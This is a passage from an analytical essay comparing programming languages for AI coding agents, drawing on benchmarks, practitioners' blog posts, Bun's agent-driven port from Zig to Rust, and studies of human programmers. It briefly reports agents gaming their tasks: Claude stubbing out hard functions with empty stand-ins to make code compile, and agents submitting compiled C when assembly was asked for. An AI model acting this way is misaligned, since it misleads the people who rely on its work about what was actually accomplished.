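MirrorCode uses 25 programs, so a single peculiarity like Clojure's byte conversion is much less likely to decide a language's result than it was in Luu's two usable tasks. But Luu tested many more languages, including several dynamic ones and several that are both terse and obscure. MirrorCode can't show whether Ruby is cheaper than Java, or whether J is a bad choice. Its three attempts per program are also too few to measure how often an agent makes a particular error, which Luu could do with 40 decoders.

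The ban on outside libraries makes the language comparison cleaner but less like ordinary work. Programmers often choose Python for its libraries, and Ada has far fewer. MirrorCode and Luu's zstd task provide little evidence about jobs that mostly involve connecting existing packages.

The biggest difference is in the scoring. Luu scored programs by the share of tests they passed, whereas MirrorCode gives no credit for a program that fails even one. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on an obscure command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls these versions near-perfect, but they do not count as solved.

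This rule magnifies small differences between languages. Suppose an agent's program has a 99.95% chance of passing each of 2,000 independent tests. It passes all of them 37% of the time. If a less familiar language lowers the chance on each test to 99.9%, the program passes all of them 14% of the time. The two languages would look identical under Luu's scoring method. Real tests aren't independent, because one bug often breaks many of them, but the effect is in the same direction. That makes it more impressive that Fable 5 did almost as well in Ada as in Go.

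The strict rule also discards information. The Decoder reports that models typically passed at least 90% of the tests on programs they failed to solve, but a solve rate counts all of these programs simply as failures. This is one reason the errors on the leaderboard are so large. Epoch AI would need many more runs to compare languages precisely by solve rate than by the share of tests passed.

A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter made a different criticism, arguing that most of the programs are collections of standalone functions with little overall structure, which agents can write one at a time, and that real projects lack the ideal arrangement of having an original program to consult. The first point is less true of programs like interpreters, whose parts depend heavily on each other, but it partly applies to gotree, which has more than 40 commands. An agent that adds one separate command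 after another seldom breaks code elsewhere, so MirrorCode may show little of the advantage that compilers give static languages.

### Translating programs into five languages

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, compared languages using newer models in *Code Migration* (2026). Agents translated 30 open-source command-line programs, each written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++, into the other four languages, for a total of 120 tasks. Unlike MirrorCode's agents, they could read the original source code. They could not see the tests, which numbered about 100 to 400 per program, and the score is the share of tests that the new program passes. A checker also confirmed that each new program was in the requested language, which would have caught the agents that gave Luu compiled C in place of assembly.

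These are the scores of some of the 79 models:

| Model | Python | Java | Kotlin | Rust | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70.6% | 71.5% | 67.7% | 70.7% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.5% | 76.6% | 68.1% | 55.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 68.7% | 66.9% | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.5% | 55.7% | 62.6% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.9% | 49.8% | 48.4% | 40.7% | 49.7% |
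| Average of all 79 | 22.9% | 23.1% | 22.6% | 21.9% | 22.2% |

The averages are close, with Java only 1.2 points ahead of Rust. Python, again the only dynamic language, is second, between two static ones. But the averages understate the differences for strong models, because dozens of the 79 models scored below 20% in almost everything, which left little room for their scores to differ between languages. Among the five models that scored highest on these programs, Java averaged 70.4%, Python 65.5% and Rust 63.1%.

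Even those differences aren't enough to rank the languages. Each language's average covers a slightly different set of programs, since agents never translated a program into the language it was already in. If the programs originally written in Rust were unusually hard, they would lower every language's average except Rust's. The best language also changes from one model to the next. Fable 5 did best in Python, Gemini 4 Argon in Java and GPT-6 Astra, narrowly, in Rust. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Luu used, scored at least 7 points lower in Rust than in any other language.

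The choice of pass mark also changes the ranking of models. Fable 5 ranked sixth on these programs by share of tests passed, but it was the only model to pass every test on any of the 120 tasks, and it did so on 6. Under MirrorCode's rule, Vals AI would have had almost nothing to compare. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that has revised tests, so small differences in the scores deserve even less weight.

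Vals AI reports costs by model but not by language. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes translations from the old business language COBOL into Java, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.7% at an average of $113 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.1% at $6.51. The costs of those two models differ by a factor of 17, compared with the 25% that separated Ada from the average language on MirrorCode.

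## Practitioners' reports and the choices agents make

Most benchmarks end when the agent has written or translated a program. Programmers who use agents at work also have to wait for tests, read the code and change it later, and some judge languages by how well that goes. Armin Ronacher (2025), who created the Python web framework Flask, tried agents in several languages on his own projects and recommended Go for new server software. Python had been his first choice, but agents often wrote Python code with faults that they then had trouble fixing. He expected his 2025 post to "age very poorly". Eight months later, in *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) reported using JavaScript for jobs he would once have done in Python, because agents did much better with TypeScript, the typed version of JavaScript. He gives no measurements, but his reasons, like those of other practitioners, are specific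 enough to test.

### Compiler feedback

Mark Seemann argues for very strict compilers in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026), a post on the ploeh blog. Some static languages let a programmer define a type as a list of alternatives, such as payment by card, bank transfer or cash. If an agent adds vouchers to the list and the compiler treats warnings as errors, the program won't build until all the code that distinguishes between kinds of payment also handles vouchers. Seemann's example of a suitable language is Idris, whose types can express even more than Haskell's, though he doesn't expect it to become a standard choice.

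In August 2025, Ronacher argued for simpler types. Go's compiler enforces types strictly, but the types are simple, so a model has less to work out when it reads a library or its own code.

Seemann's view suggests that agents should do especially well in Haskell, while Ronacher's suggests they should do better in Go. Endoh's Haskell programs cost about 50% more than his Go programs, and Luu found no special advantage for Haskell. Both results favor Ronacher's view, but those agents were writing new programs, and Seemann's argument is strongest for changes to large existing ones. A direct test would have agents make the same changes with and without type checking, and count the mistakes that hidden tests catch. Evil Martians did something close to this on a Ruby application, and the type checkers made almost no difference to the share of tasks solved. This is a weak test of Seemann's idea,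 though, because nobody had designed the application around types.

Ronacher also objects to types that the compiler can infer but a reader can't see. The line `total = price(order)` doesn't show whether the total is a whole number, a decimal or a record that includes the currency. A programmer's editor can show the type because it runs a language server, a program that analyzes the project in the background. Agents often don't use one, and it may not help with a fragment of code from a manual. An agent then has to open more files, or guess and wait for an error message.

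Type inference kept Haskell and F# compact in Alderson's count, but if Ronacher is right, it also increases what agents have to read. A researcher could test this by using a tool to write the inferred types into a copy of a project, then comparing how many files agents open and how many errors they make in each version. Weaker models had trouble with OCaml, which relies heavily on inference. This fits Ronacher's argument, but a lack of training data explains it at least as well.

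### Indentation and text search

In Python, indentation determines which lines belong together. To make ten existing lines run only under a certain condition, an agent has to add a line above them and indent all ten correctly. In Go, it can add an opening line and a closing brace, then let a formatter fix the indentation. Ronacher says agents making small edits often ignore indentation and rely on a formatter to clean it up later. He also says models miscount closing parentheses in languages like Lisp and Scheme.

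Counting failed edits to existing files would test the point about indentation. Python's good results in Endoh's benchmark don't settle it, because an agent writing a new program can produce a whole file at once. Carroll's agents did edit an existing Python package, but most of their extra commands were searches for a working copy of Python.

Agents navigate a project largely by searching its text. Go code normally includes the package name when it uses something from another package, as in `context.Context`, which shows where the item comes from. Other languages make it easier to rename items on import or pass them through files that only re-export them. Ronacher finds that agents then import from the wrong place or fill their context with files they didn't need. A researcher could remove the renames and re-exports from a project and count how many files agents open before their first correct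 edit.

### One usual style and a large standard library

Go has a standard formatter and is designed to offer few ways to write the same thing. Balahan and Seroter (2026) argue in *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering* that this gives models more consistent code to learn from and makes their output easier to check. Both work for Google, which develops Go, and they offer no measurements.

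If consistent training data mattered a lot, models should write Go unusually well. But on Multi-LCB's contest problems, models scored much lower on average in Go than in Python, and agents rebuilding programs for MirrorCode had similar solve rates in all six languages. Go's consistency might still make programs easier to change. To test this, researchers could have agents write the same program many times in each language, then ask new agents to make the same change to every version. If Balahan and Seroter are right, the effort required should vary less among the Go versions than among those in other languages.

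Ronacher adds that Go changes slowly, so models are less likely to write outdated code. Elixir has also been stable, but most models did worse in it than in Python on the LeetCode problems, so stability alone isn't enough.

Balahan and Seroter also praise Go's large standard library, because an agent that can use built-in code is less likely to add an abandoned or malicious package. Ronacher also prefers to avoid outside packages, but he thinks the range of libraries available in a language now matters less. When he needed an Ethernet driver in JavaScript, he had an agent write one, although versions existed in Rust, C and Go.

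Python's slightly lower cost on MirrorCode may come from its large standard library or from models' familiarity with the language. A cleaner test would forbid part of the standard library in one language and measure the extra cost. To test the security claim, researchers would need to give agents internet access and count the risky packages they install.

### Fast, clear tools

Go's test command reuses earlier results when the code hasn't changed, so an agent doesn't have to work out which tests to run. In Rust, Ronacher's agents sometimes failed because they misunderstood how to call `cargo test`. Luu has had similar trouble with Codex, and thinks instructions for using cargo are worth the context window space they take up. Ronacher gives Swift as an example of a language with good training data but poor tools. Models are good at the language itself, but building a Mac or iPhone app can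 be so awkward that agents struggle anyway.

Speed matters because agents build, test and fix code repeatedly, dozens of times per task according to spf13 in *Why TypeScript 7.0 Was Rewritten in Go*. If an agent runs 60 checks, a one-second check adds a minute to the session and a 30-second check adds half an hour. Waiting uses no tokens, so a comparison of token counts would miss this difference. Ronacher found Python slow because his agents kept starting small test scripts that each had to load the whole application.

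Clear error messages help too. Ronacher's agents sometimes tried to start a server that was already running, so he changed the start command to exit with a message that the services were running. In the session he describes, the agent then read the log, found the server's address and carried on.

Changing the tools while keeping the language tests the effect of the tools separately. Carroll did this with his Python package, and the few sessions he ran afterwards were much shorter. This is more direct evidence than there is for the other arguments.

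### Code that people can review

Wes McKinney (2026), who created the Python data library pandas, thinks that agents weaken the case for Python. He attributes Python's success to how easy people find it to read and write, and argues that this ease doesn't benefit agents, while program speed still matters. Balahan and Seroter argue instead that readability matters more than before, because if agents write most of the code, people spend their time reviewing it.

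The disagreement is partly about who reviews the code. McKinney (2026), in *AI Agents, The Mythical Agent Month, and My Wild AI Coding Setup*, calls the unreviewed output of Claude Opus 4.6 "a bunch of hot garbage", but wants other agents to review it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, also relies heavily on automation. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he says Claude's code should meet a higher standard than human code, and lists automatic style rules, tests and reviews as ways to enforce it. Teams can set up most of these checks in any mainstream language.

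Ronacher worries that teams will lose a consistent understanding of their software when people stop reading code. Programmers used to have to study a colleague's code and ask questions before changing it, and he thinks this slow process maintained that understanding. A readable language can't preserve it if everyone leaves the reading to agents.

Researchers could test code review by putting the same bugs into equivalent programs in several languages, then recording how many bugs people and agents find and how long they take. To test maintenance, they could have agents make 20 successive changes to a program, each in a new session, and run holdout tests after every change. Endoh's benchmark and Alderson's test of web frameworks each included only one round of additions. Luu suspects that AI companies may know more about these questions than they have published.

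### The default to Python

When agents can choose a language, they often choose Python. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code do research in 13 areas of computer science. Each agent did three projects in each area, choosing an idea, running experiments and writing a paper. Nearly all the code in the 117 projects was Python, and the rest was shell scripts. No agent wrote any C, C++, Rust or Go, even for operating system design, where C or C++ would be more common.

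Python was a sensible choice for many of these projects. Eight of the 13 areas were forms of machine learning, such as computer vision, where most of the standard libraries are for Python. But habit would produce the same pattern, because a model trained on thousands of Python research projects will tend to choose Python again, whether or not another language would work better.

The agents' success rates wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose agents choose Python for 95 jobs and finish 60% of them, and choose Go for five jobs and finish 80%. Go may be the better language, or the agents may have used it only for easy jobs. Researchers would have to assign the language at random to tell which. The GPT models scored better on ProgramBench without the original program's language, which suggests that agents don't always choose well.

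### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

If agents can translate a program cheaply, a poor first choice of language does less harm. The best-known example is Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5, so he has an interest in presenting the work favorably. But others can check some of his account. Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which is evidence that the new Bun was in use.

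Sumner wanted to leave Zig because of memory errors. JavaScript frees memory automatically, but Zig programmers have to free it themselves, and Bun mixes the two. Forgetting to free memory causes a leak, and freeing it twice can crash the program. Rust can run the clean-up code automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes. The alternative was a set of rules for Zig programmers, but Sumner considered compiler errors "a better feedback loop than a style guide".

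He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another fixed them. The first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves.

Compiler feedback had limits here too. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. The reviewing agents also caught serious memory errors in code that had compiled. These errors got past the compiler because Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked sections, which make up about 4% of the new code.

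Bun's tests did more to make the port possible. They are written in TypeScript and run against the finished program, so the same tests, with more than a million checks, worked for both versions. They still missed some problems, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its parentheses, while Rust's `debug_assert!` leaves that code out of the released program. One `debug_assert!` contained a necessary step, so a feature worked in testing and broke after release.

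The new version fixes 128 bugs. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Rust isn't the only cause, because the team also improved its tools for finding leaks. But Sumner says the team abandoned an earlier attempt to fix this leak in Zig because they were less confident in the change without automatic clean-up.

Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, concluded that projects are no longer locked into a programming language. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he said Bun could probably move to any language in a week or two, and called Rust "expendable".

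The port supports this for a project like Bun. It used about $165,000 of tokens at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. At the same price per line, porting a 20,000-line program would cost about $6,000. But many projects' tests are written in the same language as the program and call its functions directly. Agents would have to translate those tests too, and could make the same mistake in the tests and the program. Sumner also knew the old code well and spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions.

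Easy porting lets teams reverse their first choice of language, but it doesn't make languages equally good. Sumner moved Bun from Zig to Rust because he believed Rust would prevent errors that kept recurring. If porting becomes routine, teams will choose languages more often, and they will still need evidence about which one suits their program.

### Studies of human programmers

Researchers tried to measure the effects of language design long before coding agents existed, but they ran few rigorous experiments. One systematic search described by the University of Washington's AccessComputing project found only 22 randomized trials from the 1950s to 2012. In his 2014 review, *Literature review on the benefits of static types*, Luu reports that most studies of typing found very small effects, if any. Differences between programmers were usually larger than differences between languages. Luu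 likes typed languages, but he hadn't noticed any gain in his own productivity from using them.

By Luu's count, only three controlled experiments found an effect large enough to matter in practice, and all had serious problems. In one, the C, C++ and Java programmers were students who had to start as soon as they received the task, while the Python and Perl programmers were volunteers who timed themselves, some after thinking about the problem for days or weeks. In another, the researchers chose a task on which they expected types to help. In the third, a 90-minute hardware design contest, none of the five people using the typed language finished, but the setup that language requires might matter much less on a longer project, as with the static languages in Endoh's benchmark.

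The experiment with Java and Groovy had a more careful design. *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2013) used Groovy simply as Java without type declarations. Of the 36 participants, 30 were students, and 33 finished. Each did nine tasks in both languages, with one group starting in Java and the other in Groovy. To stop people from reusing their answers, the researchers took a video game of about 1,300 lines and renamed everything in one version so that it looked like an email program.

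Types helped with the five tasks that required people to find and combine between two and 12 classes, the building blocks of the program. In the other four, as described above, types helped with type errors but not with errors of logic. In one of those four, a command received a player and a game level in the wrong order. Java's compiler reported the mistake immediately, while the Groovy program failed later, in a different place. People using Groovy also switched between files more often, which resembles Ronacher's complaint about agents having to search for missing type information.

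The researchers avoided loops and recursion, which left only trivial bugs. They also provided no documentation and removed hints about types from the variable names, so the Groovy programmers had less help than they would normally get.

Agents remove several of the reasons for such small tasks. A person remembers a problem after solving it once, but an agent can start fresh 40 times in each language. Researchers can also keep the loops and average out the variation with more runs. At Luu's figure of about $20 per zstd decoder, 40 decoders in each of two languages would cost about $1,600. The same 80 decoders would cost $640,000 if a programmer spent two weeks on each at $100 an hour.

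Agents could also repeat some of the older studies on a larger scale. In one that Luu reviewed, a researcher translated four Python programs, totaling 7,576 lines, into Haskell to see what the type system would catch, and found 17 bugs. Agents could translate hundreds of programs, but someone would have to check which bugs were in the originals and which came from the translation.

More runs on a few tasks don't show whether the results apply to programming as a whole. Repeated runs of one model are also more like testing the same programmer many times than testing many programmers. Using several models would help, but they learn from much of the same public code, and companies replace them every few months. The study of Java and Groovy had 33 participants, whereas Luu's Clojure decoders all came from one model, and most of the medium-effort ones had the same mistake.
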